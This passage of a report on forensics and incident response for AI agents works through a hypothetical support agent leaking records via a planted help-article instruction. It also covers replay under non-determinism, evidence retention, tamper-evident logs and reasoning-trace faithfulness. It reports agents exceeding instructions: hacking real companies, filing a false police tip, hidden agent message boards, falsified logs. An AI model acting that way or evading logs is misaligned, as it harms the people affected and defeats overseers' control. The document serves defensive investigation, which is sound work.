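These kinds overlap. An injected instruction can make an agent save a false memory, which affects later runs after the original text is gone. Broad permissions make every other kind worse. The hardest boundary is between ambiguous orders and uninstructed action. Anthropic had told the model in the Philadelphia case not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms, which suggests the orders were ambiguous. In another test, the same model broke an explicit rule, apparently by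 mistake. It had been told to stop before the final submission, but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

Google's case is open to a similar dispute. One of the three companies had the same name as the fictional company that Gemini was told to target, and the model guessed a password to get in. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google does not count the behaviour as misalignment and says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. This looks like a badly specified task from the test operators' perspective, but the three companies experienced an intrusion and should take the same first steps as they would against a human intruder.

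### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents that arise while organisations train or evaluate agents. The document uses "super intelligence", the current federal term for AI, and defines a "super intelligence control incident". As National Law Review reports it, the definition has three parts:

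- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator set to define the task's scope or keep humans in oversight.

A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. OpenAI's discovery of its agents' message board on 27 June would have counted as at least a near-miss.

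"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a planted instruction (injection) or the model was acting on a deliberately built backdoor, so the definition excludes both, even when they cause the same damage as an uninstructed action.

The TechRadar piece calls this a blind spot, which seems only partly fair because prompt injection can already count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition. The agencies wanted a name for cases in which the AI system is the source of the harm, and they accept that such an event can also be a cybersecurity incident. Their definition also includes implicit policies, so the false homicide tip could qualify even though nobody had forbidden forms, if someone judges it "significant".

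The label may matter outside the response team. According to National Law Review, the definition will probably shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, so an organisation that picks the wrong label on the first day may have to defend it later.

### The first hour at the shop

Suppose the shop learns of a leak from a customer's complaint. Within 20 minutes, responders have found the email the agent sent and a matching tool call in the harness's record. They now want to know whether this is a control incident.

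Responders have to rule out every adversarial source before they can conclude that the agent acted uninstructed, so they usually reach that conclusion long after the first hour. The agent had read a ticket, a help article, a customer record and perhaps some saved memories before it acted. The harness may have logged the article's title but not its wording, and someone may have edited the article since. If responders find the planted line, injection becomes the likely explanation, but they still need tests to connect it to this email because the agent ignores that line about 99 times in 100. If they find nothing, they may have missed a hidden instruction, or the model may have a backdoor, which the shop cannot check for when the model runs on the provider's servers.

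Guessing is risky because each kind of incident needs different first actions. If the shop suspects a stolen key and only replaces it, but the real cause is injection, the harness loads the new key and the agent keeps leaking records. Deleting only the article because the shop suspects injection destroys the best evidence, and a thief who has the key can still use it.

It is safer to start with a response that works for all five kinds of incident. The shop can revoke the agent's email and database keys without replacing them, which cuts off both the agent and anyone who has stolen the keys. It can also save the trajectory, the memory and the article before anyone changes them. Up to 2,000 tickets a day would then wait for a human. UK AISI accepted a similar disruption on 28 July, when it stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. When it published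 its report, it still could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

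## Replaying an incident when the agent does not repeat itself

The shop has now cut off its support agent and saved the evidence of how it leaked customer records. It can next try to reproduce the leak by giving the agent the same ticket and help article. In this example, the agent follows the planted instruction about once in 100 readings, so the first attempt will almost certainly produce an ordinary reply about refunds.

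Microsoft argues that agents' inconsistent behavior breaks the replay routine that responders have relied on for decades. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, likewise warn that a malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next. How much this matters depends on what responders are trying to establish and on the source of the variation, some of which they can remove.

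### Random choices and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score for every possible token. The software that serves the model turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the deployer can often choose. A low temperature favours the token with the highest score. Suppose only two tokens are in play, one that begins a normal reply and one that begins the leak, and the first scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the leak about 12% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 2% of the time. At zero it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the leak never starts.

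A responder who sets the temperature to zero to get steady results may see the same harmless reply every time and wrongly clear the article. The re-run has to use the original temperature. The responder could also try to reproduce the original random choices by reusing the seed, the number from which the software generates them, but *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making model output repeatable, notes that the same prompt can produce different text even when the settings and seed are fixed.

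### Why output varies at temperature zero

The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A common explanation was that graphics chips do many additions in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects that explanation. In the passages Willison (2025) quotes, they point out that a model's computation usually contains no step whose result depends on which processor finishes first. They attribute the differences between replies to the load on the server. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with traffic. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the reply to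 the shop's ticket depends slightly on how many other people are using the model at that moment. This happens on other kinds of processor too.

Horace He and colleagues asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. A rounding difference can change which token the model picks only where two tokens have almost equal scores. But every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single change can alter the rest of the text.

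The team then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these "batch-invariant kernels" (a kernel is a small program that runs on the chip), all 1,000 replies were identical.

Eighty different texts would not necessarily lead to 80 different actions. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, for example, because Queens is part of New York City. For an agent, rounding matters when two almost equally likely tokens lead to different tool calls.

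Making output repeatable slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of the original kernels at about 61.5%, falling to about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, improved the integration. *CoRun* reports a slowdown of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication, one of the basic operations in a model. *LLM-42* (Gond and colleagues, 2026) found that one request for repeatable output could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower kernels too.

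Newer designs try to avoid this. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then checks it and redoes any part that differs from the repeatable version. CoRun and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the standard kernels and fix the batch's shape, which wastes computing power on empty slots when there are few requests. *Vosti* (Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses formal verification to show that the serving software gives repeatable output under stated assumptions.

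In January 2026 Gond and colleagues wrote that people used deterministic inference, which makes model output repeatable, mostly for debugging and verification. By September *Vosti* listed vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek as having brought related modes into production software. But for investigators to replay an incident reliably, the mode must already be on when it happens. If the agent leaked records in ordinary mode, its output depended on the batch of requests processed together, which probably nobody recorded. Switching to deterministic mode afterwards makes the re-runs match one another, but they may still differ from the original. An organization that uses a provider's hosted model can't turn the mode on unless the provider offers it.

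### Changes to the model, its sources and its memory

Changes by the provider can affect a re-run much more than rounding does. The provider may update the model without changing its name, or change the filters around it. If the new version is better at ignoring planted instructions, the re-runs will not reproduce the leak even though the article caused it. Some providers let deployers request a fixed version, but they also retire old ones.

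Organisations that hold their own models can keep a copy. In practices published in October, NIST and two other US agencies ask developers to preserve model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as far as an investigation needs them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that this also covers the surrounding environments. OpenAI, which locked away its research model's files in July, could in principle run that model again. The shop cannot, because its model runs on someone else's servers.

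Web pages and databases change too. An editor may correct the help article, or the attacker may delete the planted line once it has worked. These changes accumulate the longer an incident goes unnoticed, and Anthropic found the false tip to Philadelphia police only after 72 days. Investigators also can't use some live systems for a replay. Repeating the Medicare case on the real portal would have meant breaking into it again.

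The agent's first run can change the starting point of the next, for example by closing the ticket or saving a new memory. RockCyber warns that the next request overwrites some of the evidence. Wise's *When an AI Agent Is the Suspect* adds that systems typically do not keep the full text assembled for the model once it has replied. Many harnesses also replace the early part of a long run with a summary, so the conversation left at the end may differ from what the model read at the decisive step.

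### Three procedures that people call replay

Part of the disagreement about replay is over what the word means. Microsoft uses it to mean tracing a fault that recurs with the same input. Meghnagi and colleagues use it to mean reconstructing events from logs, which they contrast with running the system again. For agents, it helps to separate three procedures.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
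|---|---|---|---|
| Playback of recorded outputs | The model's original replies, the tool calls and their results | What the agent did through the harness, and how the harness handled it | Whether the model would do it again |
| Re-run on the recorded context | The exact text the model received, the same model version and the same settings | How often the model chooses the action from that point | Why it did so on the day; whether other safeguards would stop the action |
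| Live re-run of the whole task | A working harness with its tools, data and memory | Whether the system as a whole can still fail | What happened originally, if anything has changed since |

During playback, the model generates no new text. Barking Iguana, a personal site on software development, calls this "a lookup, not a generation" and notes that it still works after the provider has retired the model. At the shop, responders could feed the agent's recorded reply into a copy of the harness with the email tool disconnected. The harness would produce the same email to the same address every time. They might then find that the harness never compares the recipient with the customer on the ticket. That is an ordinary software defect, which they can trace and fix as usual.

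Playback is only as accurate and complete as the records. It also leaves out anything that happened outside the harness, such as an attacker using a stolen key.

In a re-run on the recorded context, responders send the saved text to the model again with no tools connected. The model may try to send an email, but no email is sent, so responders can safely repeat the test hundreds of times. They can also start at the turn just before the leak without re-running the earlier turns. Following the run further is harder because once the model makes a tool call it did not make originally, there is no recorded result to return, and responders must either stop or make one up.

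A live re-run tests the whole system, including how the agent finds documents and what its permissions allow. The shop should run it in a test copy with invented customers. The result is good evidence of how the system behaves now but weak evidence of how it behaved during the incident, because a clean run may be due to an edited article, a new model version or luck.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

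Suppose the agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the behaviour at least once with confidence c, responders need

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ c, which is the same as (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − c). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

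n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For the support agent, p is 1%. With 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, which rounds up to 299 runs.

| Chance of the behaviour in each run | Runs needed for 95% confidence | Runs needed for 99% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The same equation gives the highest leak rate consistent with n clean runs. At 95% confidence, that rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 2.95%, which at 2,000 tickets a day would mean about 60 leaks a day, three times as many as before the investigation. An agent that still leaks at the original 1% would get through 100 runs without a leak 37% of the time. To rule out more than one leak a day at the same confidence level, the shop would need about 5,990 clean runs.

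All these figures assume that the rate is the same in every run, which may be badly wrong. Suppose 2% of tickets contain wording that makes the agent leak half the time, and the other 98% never cause a leak. The overall rate is still 1%. But if responders re-run one of the harmless tickets, they will see no leak in 299 runs, or even in 10,000. If they use the recorded context of an actual leak, five runs will probably be enough to reproduce it. They should start with that context, since a run that leaked probably had a higher than average risk of leaking.

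Seeing the behaviour once shows that it is possible but gives only a rough idea of how often it happens. For example, a result of three leaks in 299 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Most companies can afford a few hundred short support runs. The attack on Hugging Face would be harder to replay because its hundreds of agents reacted to one another's notes, so a second attempt could easily go differently from the start.

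### What a reproducibility envelope would contain

Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity writes in the programme for NIST's May 2026 workshop that forensics "collapse without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". He seems to mean records that would let someone reproduce what an agent did. The abstract doesn't list them, but the sources of variation between runs suggest what they would have to include.

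| Contents | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model at each turn, with standing instructions, tool descriptions and anything the harness inserted | Restores lost or shortened context |
| The model's raw output, before any filtering | Makes playback possible |
| The exact model version, or the weights if the organisation holds them | Guards against silent updates |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | Repeats the random choices |
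| Serving software, chip type and batch settings | Limits rounding differences |
| Every tool call with its full result, and copies of the pages and documents read | Replaces sources that have since changed |
| The agent's memory before and after the run | Restores the starting point |
| The versions of the harness, its configuration and the agent's permissions | Recreates the software around the model |

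Several published lists overlap with this one. Wise, who writes for Zenity, covers most of it and also recommends recording the authority behind each tool call. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* adds a record of where the agent's output went next. tairc's *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run* is about model evaluation, but one of its points applies here too, that the prompt must be saved exactly as the model received it, including text that software inserted automatically. Neither Wise nor RockCyber mentions chip type or batch settings, which only the operator of the model's servers can record.

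Nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong, so the shop would have to capture an envelope for all 2,000 tickets a day, most of which contain customers' personal details. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop recognised this conflict between keeping prompts for investigators and protecting their contents. NIST plans to look at logging guidance for AI, including forensic evidence, but has set no deadline.

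An incomplete envelope seems to limit an investigation rather than ruin it. If the seed or the chip type is missing, responders can't repeat the run exactly, but they can still estimate how often the model misbehaves by re-running it. If the provider has retired the model, they can't re-run it, but they can still play back the recorded run. The investigation is in serious trouble only when the outputs and tool calls are gone and no other system recorded their effects. Hugging Face had no complete envelope for the agents that attacked it, but still produced a detailed timeline.

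### The comparison with human intruders

Wise writes that traditional forensics and incident response assume that systems behave the same way every time. That assumption largely holds for machines but has never held for the people who break into them. When an intruder uses an accounts clerk's mailbox, investigators work from the logs and don't need the intruder to repeat the actions. NIST's recommended forensic process also starts with data from the event and has no step that requires the event to recur.

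Despite the title of their paper, Meghnagi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about agents, that investigators should rely mainly on logs. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a debrief after an AI-driven attack where someone asked whether the response had just been the standard playbook done faster. The answer was mostly yes. One of the hard parts was quickly turning tens of thousands of traces into a single timeline, which is a problem of volume.

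The comparison to a thief works best when the agent belongs to someone else. A company that locks out a thief doesn't need to understand or reform them. But the support agent is part of the shop's own system, and the shop wants to use it again. That makes it more like a clerk who has fallen for a phishing email. Employers can't prove that the clerk will never click on another one, so they send test emails to see how many staff click, train them, and add two-step login to limit the damage from a stolen password.

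The shop can test its agent much more thoroughly than an employer can test a clerk, because it can present the same context 299 times and the model will have no memory of earlier attempts unless the harness supplies one. Non-determinism makes an agent harder to investigate than most ordinary software, though still easier to investigate than a person. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, such as bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, and engineers have long used repeated tests to find them.

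### Where non-determinism causes real trouble

Responders can usually establish what happened without running anything again. They have more trouble confirming a cause, reproducing the fault for the provider and proving that a fix works.

An engineer may need only two runs to confirm the cause of a conventional defect, one with the suspect input and one without it. The support agent would probably leak nothing in either run, so responders have to compare leak rates over hundreds of runs, with and without the planted line. Even a clear difference shows only that the line makes leaks more likely, and responders need further evidence to connect the line to one particular email.

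At the same leak rate, an engineer at the provider who tries the shop's example ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no leak, and may close the report. The shop should therefore send the recorded context, the model version, the settings and a count of leaks, such as three in 299 runs. It will probably have to remove customers' details first. Any change to the text can change the model's behaviour, so the shop should measure the rate again on the edited version before sending it. The provider may then be able to investigate further, because it controls the servers and may still have the old version of the model.

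Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* states that a single test pass cannot verify a fix when behaviour is non-deterministic, and recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair. This is right for changes to the model or its instructions, because the evidence that they work can only be statistical. A series of clean runs is also weak evidence that the fix will hold if an attacker rewords the planted line.

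A fix in the harness is easier to prove. Suppose the shop now restricts the agent to sending email only to the customer's address on the ticket. Responders can replay the recorded tool call and check that the harness refuses it. The rule stays the same whatever the model writes, so one test of that call is as conclusive as it would be for any other program.

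## What evidence an agent leaves and who holds it

Responders can reconstruct a leak only from records, and the shop controls only some of them. The shop has to work out which records exist, who has them and how long they will be kept.

### Ten kinds of evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. A provider can examine the model's weights and training data. A deployer can usually examine its own logs, prompts, documents and tool calls, but not the model itself. An outsider, such as a regulator, may start with only the agent's visible behaviour. The table is written from the position of a deployer like the shop, which uses a model on someone else's servers.

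| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How quickly it disappears | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) and settings | Deployer | At the next change, unless the deployer keeps old versions | What had the deployer told the agent to do? |
| User's input | Deployer; sometimes the provider | Depends on each one's retention period | What did someone ask for? |
| Retrieved documents | Owner of the source; deployer, if it saved a copy | Whenever someone edits the source | Did the agent read a planted instruction? |
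| Tool calls and results | Deployer; the tool's owner has a separate record | Hours to years | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Memory | Deployer | The next run may overwrite it | Did an earlier run influence this one? |
| Reasoning trace | Provider; deployer gets all, part or none of it | The full text may never reach the deployer | What reasons did the model write down? |
| Model version | Provider; deployer may know only a name | When the provider updates or retires the model | Which model took the action? |
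| Permission grants | Deployer's identity team | New permissions replace old ones; the log of grants may last longer | Was the agent allowed to do this, and who approved it? |
| Files on the host machine | Deployer, or the provider if it hosts the agent | Temporary files can go within hours | What did the agent create, change or delete? |
| Logs of the systems it acted on | Owner of each system | Depends on the owner's settings | Did the action take effect? |

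Providers also keep usage and billing records. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, notes that these may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot reach the model. They might help the shop work out when the agent called the model, but they would not contain the planted instruction.

### A forensic study of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as Telegram. It can run commands, send email and schedule its own tasks. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what an investigator could recover from a machine running OpenClaw.

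The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to find where it stores data. They then installed it on a clean Linux virtual machine and carried out one action at a time, such as sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent (a helper agent that takes on part of a task). After each action, they copied the whole disk and compared it with the previous copy to list the files that were created, changed, renamed or deleted. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining files against the actions they had carried out.

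Nearly all the evidence OpenClaw left was in one hidden folder. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the model's replies, any reasoning the provider returned, and every tool call with its result. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript. It also keeps backups of its settings, so investigators can estimate which configuration was in force on a given day. The transcripts record the agent's edits to its memory files but not edits the owner made by hand, so investigators can only partly reconstruct old versions of those files.

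Other traces are short-lived. OpenClaw's runtime logs are a second record of tool calls, so if a call appears there but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript. But each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so a responder who restarts the agent to see whether it still works may destroy evidence. By default, OpenClaw also drops each entry from its list of subagent runs after at most 60 minutes.

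What Gruber and Hilgert could not settle in general was whether the agent had done what its user asked. They suggest sorting each action into one of four groups: the user ordered it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous order, the agent started it unprompted, or nobody can tell. Investigators can often follow a transcript from a user's message through to a tool call, but several things can mislead them:

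- OpenClaw does not save the full text that the model received. It sometimes keeps a summary of which files went into the prompt, but this may cover only the latest run.
- In a subagent's transcript, instructions from the main agent carry the label "user". Someone who reads only that file could blame a person for an order the agent wrote.
- With some models, OpenClaw hides reasoning and tool calls from the user. An entry in the transcript therefore doesn't prove that the user saw it.
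- The same request can leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks, so a missing job does not prove that nobody asked.

Gruber and Hilgert also knew what they had asked the agent to do, which a real investigator would not. They tested one assistant on one operating system, left out network traffic and working memory, and did not test whether the evidence lasts over longer periods. Other agents may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compare their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. That study recovered neither reasoning traces nor structured records of tool calls, but AutoGen's developers had by then withdrawn its runtime logging, and the investigators had not been looking for those kinds of evidence.

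### Custody between deployer, provider and tool owner

The shop's harness can record what it sent to the model and what it received. Only the provider can examine the model or confirm which version responded. A third company may run the tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside services. OpenAI warns customers that data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy. That company may hold the decisive record without knowing about the incident. Hugging Face, too, depended on logs from an outside sandbox.

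Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that deployers can get the shortest-lived evidence, such as the full prompt, only if logging was already on, while the provider usually holds the longest-lasting evidence, such as weights and training data. They propose "model version attestation", a timestamped record, verifiable by outsiders, that would tie an agent's behaviour to a particular model version, configuration and set of documents. Without one, an outside investigator may be testing a different model from the one involved in the incident.

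Other cloud services also split custody of evidence between customer and supplier. A company whose clerk's mailbox is on Microsoft's servers depends on Microsoft for the logs, but it can search them itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard way for AI providers to disclose evidence. The existing playbook has a step for getting logs from a supplier, but for an agent there may be no agreement about what the supplier must hand over.

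Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for companies planning their response to AI incidents, warns that contracts with AI vendors may not cover forensic cooperation. It recommends checking these contracts for cooperation duties before an incident, but does not estimate how many contracts lack such duties. For the shop, the most useful clause would probably require the provider to preserve named records as soon as the shop reports an incident.

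Reasoning traces are the clearest example of evidence that stays with the provider. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw can save only the reasoning that the provider sends. Some models return the full text, but providers such as Anthropic and Google return summaries for their leading models, along with encrypted data that the deployer can't read. The summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash were detailed enough to be useful. The METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' reasoning because OpenAI had run the agents itself. An ordinary deployer may never see equivalent text, and that text may not be truthful.

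### Retention periods and late discovery

Providers that keep copies of prompts and replies often keep them for about a month. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Its Responses API, an interface for calling its models, also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep API prompts and outputs by default, except for a group of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. *Covered Models* says Anthropic keeps data from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires otherwise. An older help article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, says Anthropic deletes all API traffic within 30 days, so a deployer should check the terms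 of its own account.

The company that holds the retained data may not be the one that made the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that when customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stays with Amazon or Google.

These periods are short compared with the delays in real cases, such as 72 days for the false police tip and about four months before Google's public confirmation. The table compares some common retention periods with the 72-day delay.

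| Record | Usual lifetime | After 72 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's list of subagent runs | 60 minutes at most by default | Gone |
| OpenClaw's runtime logs | 24 hours, then until the next start | Gone if anyone has restarted it |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Gone, unless law or a safety need extended the period |
| Responses stored through OpenAI's Responses API | At least 30 days | Possibly gone |
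| Prompts and outputs from Anthropic's Covered Models | 30 days | Gone, apart from the exceptions |
| Content that Anthropic's safety systems flagged | Up to 2 years | Possibly available |
| Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Available unless deleted |

If an organization relied on a copy kept for 30 days and discovered the leak after 72, the copy would have been deleted six weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI could investigate their own cases because they still had the transcripts. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna estimates that the relevant data often expires in seven to 30 days. Fortuna gives no source for this, but the upper figure fits the providers' published terms.

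Even if a copy survives, a deployer who requests it from the provider may not get a full transcript. Both providers keep this data mainly to detect misuse, and Anthropic's staff can't read customers' retained conversations by default.

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores no prompts or replies once it has answered a request. Anthropic may still keep flagged content, however, and its zero-retention contracts don't cover the transcripts of agents it hosts. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts with information from their own systems and to decide whether to share it with OpenAI (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). If the shop has a zero-retention contract and its harness logs only ticket numbers, perhaps nobody has the text that caused the leak.

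Both companies are now moving monitoring data into storage that customers control. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, but regulated firms objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the alternative, in which automated systems check a rolling window of activity that can stay in the customer's cloud account. This should make evidence easier for deployers to reach, but they would still have to keep it beyond the monitoring window in case an incident is discovered months later.

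### Collecting evidence before the agent stops

Digital investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI, starting with the memory of the chips running the model, followed by the full prompt, data in transit and the host machine's memory. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved records come next, and weights and training data come last. They acknowledge that recovering chip memory is mostly an aspiration and that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a range of real investigations.

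At the shop, this order might translate into the following steps:

1. Leave the agent's process running after revoking its keys, so that the machine's memory stays intact.
2. Pause the machine and copy its memory, which may still contain the last prompt the harness assembled.
3. Copy temporary logs and lists of subagents before anyone restarts anything.
4. Copy the agent's memory, the help article and the index it uses to find documents.
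5. Copy the transcripts, the settings with their backups, and the record of who granted which permissions. Then copy the whole disk.
6. Collect logs from the mail server and the customer database.

At the same time, a second person should give the provider and any tool owners the times and request numbers of the suspect runs and ask them to preserve their records. A 30-day retention period starts when the original request is made, so part of it has already passed by the time the shop discovers the leak.

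Switching off an infected laptop involves the same trade-off, since it stops the malware but erases the laptop's working memory. If the agent can still do serious harm through a connection that nobody can cut, the shop should shut the agent down and accept losing the evidence.

### Chain of custody and tamper-evident logs

Responders add each file's hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, to its chain-of-custody record. This works for an agent's files as for any others, but memory and document stores are harder to handle this way. They keep changing, so a copy proves only what they contained when it was made.

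Logs can have a similar safeguard, a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before. The technique is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, entry n has the hash

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ)

where H is a standard hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and rₙ is the content of the entry. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the operator also needs to store the latest hash somewhere the administrator cannot change it.

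A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness falsify its own log. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28. Fortuna warns that a planted instruction could make the agent itself falsify any log it has permission to write to.

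Logs can also be wrong without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls the model had made out of its logs. It rejected replies that contained several calls or an invalid one, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues also checked 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could verify without trusting the framework.

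The proposed remedy is a second log outside the harness. It captures all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the agent starts, and every file the agent changes. A program then compares the two logs for missing and added entries. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and did not report alteration in any of 84 untouched logs. The best AI reader, which had only the harness's log, caught about half of the alterations in a similar set. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes and assumed the harness could not reach the second log.

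The provider's stored copies can serve as a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every one matched their second log exactly. A deployer with a zero-retention contract cannot make this check.

Companies already have independent logs of some actions. In a hypothetical example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. An investigator with only the agent's log could conclude that the email was properly authorised. The shop can similarly use its mail server to check the agent's emails, but not what the agent read in the database.

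### Privacy and data minimisation

The longer the shop keeps prompts, the more this conflicts with protecting customers' privacy. Four months of full records would cover about 240,000 of the shop's tickets. Data-minimisation rules favour keeping only what the shop needs, and a large archive of prompts is also worth stealing.

*aiAuthZ* offers a partial answer. It encrypts the content of each entry and erases that content when the retention period ends, but keeps the entry's hash and the recorded decision. The hash chain can still be verified because the hashes depend on a fingerprint of the content instead of the encrypted text. Months later, the shop could prove that its agent had permission to send an email at a certain time, but could no longer read the instruction that caused the email. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the full text for about four months under tight access controls,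 and only the reduced entries after that.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic recording of events. Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute. The shop's support agent would probably not count as high-risk.

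### Collection tools and logging standards

AgentDFIR, a free tool, collects the files that 12 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, leave on a machine. It seals them in a package with hashes and a custody log. Because it removes nothing from the files, the package needs the same protection as the original data. The tool also grades the evidence for each action. An action is "reported" if the model only wrote that it had run a command, "observed" if there is a matching tool call, and "corroborated" if independent records from the machine or network support it.

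This is a sensible way to stop investigators from treating an agent's account as proof. But the tool reads files on a machine or exports that someone supplies, so it can't recover reasoning that only the provider holds. It also can't yet copy locked Windows files or collect from many machines at once.

Logging standards are at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft on how agents prove their identity and permissions. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. Zhao notes that these fields include the action an agent requested but omit details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, does recommend recording those details. The shop could meet the IETF draft's minimum and still have a log where an email to a customer looks the same as one that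 sends customer records to a stranger.

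## How far reasoning traces and AI-made analysis can be trusted

Two of the accounts in the shop's file come from language models. One is the reasoning trace the support agent wrote before it sent the email, and the other is a second model's analysis of the logs, which responders requested. Both tend to be fluent and plausible even when wrong, so responders need to know how reliable each is as evidence.

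### What makes a reasoning trace faithful

A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the prompt (P) through the trace (C, for "chain of thought") to the answer (A):

P → C → A

In an unfaithful run, something in the prompt affects the answer without going through the reasoning trace. At the shop, the prompt includes the line planted in the help article, and the answer is the tool call that emails the records. If the line affects that call directly, the trace may contain only sensible remarks about refunds.

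Researchers can test three properties of a reasoning trace. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Investigators mostly need completeness, because they want to know whether something missing from the trace could have caused the agent's action.

There is fairly good evidence that models' outputs depend on their reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models. Without the hints, over 99% of replies contained an item the researchers expected. With the hints, that share fell below 15% for two Qwen models and to between 26% and 44% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the type of hint.

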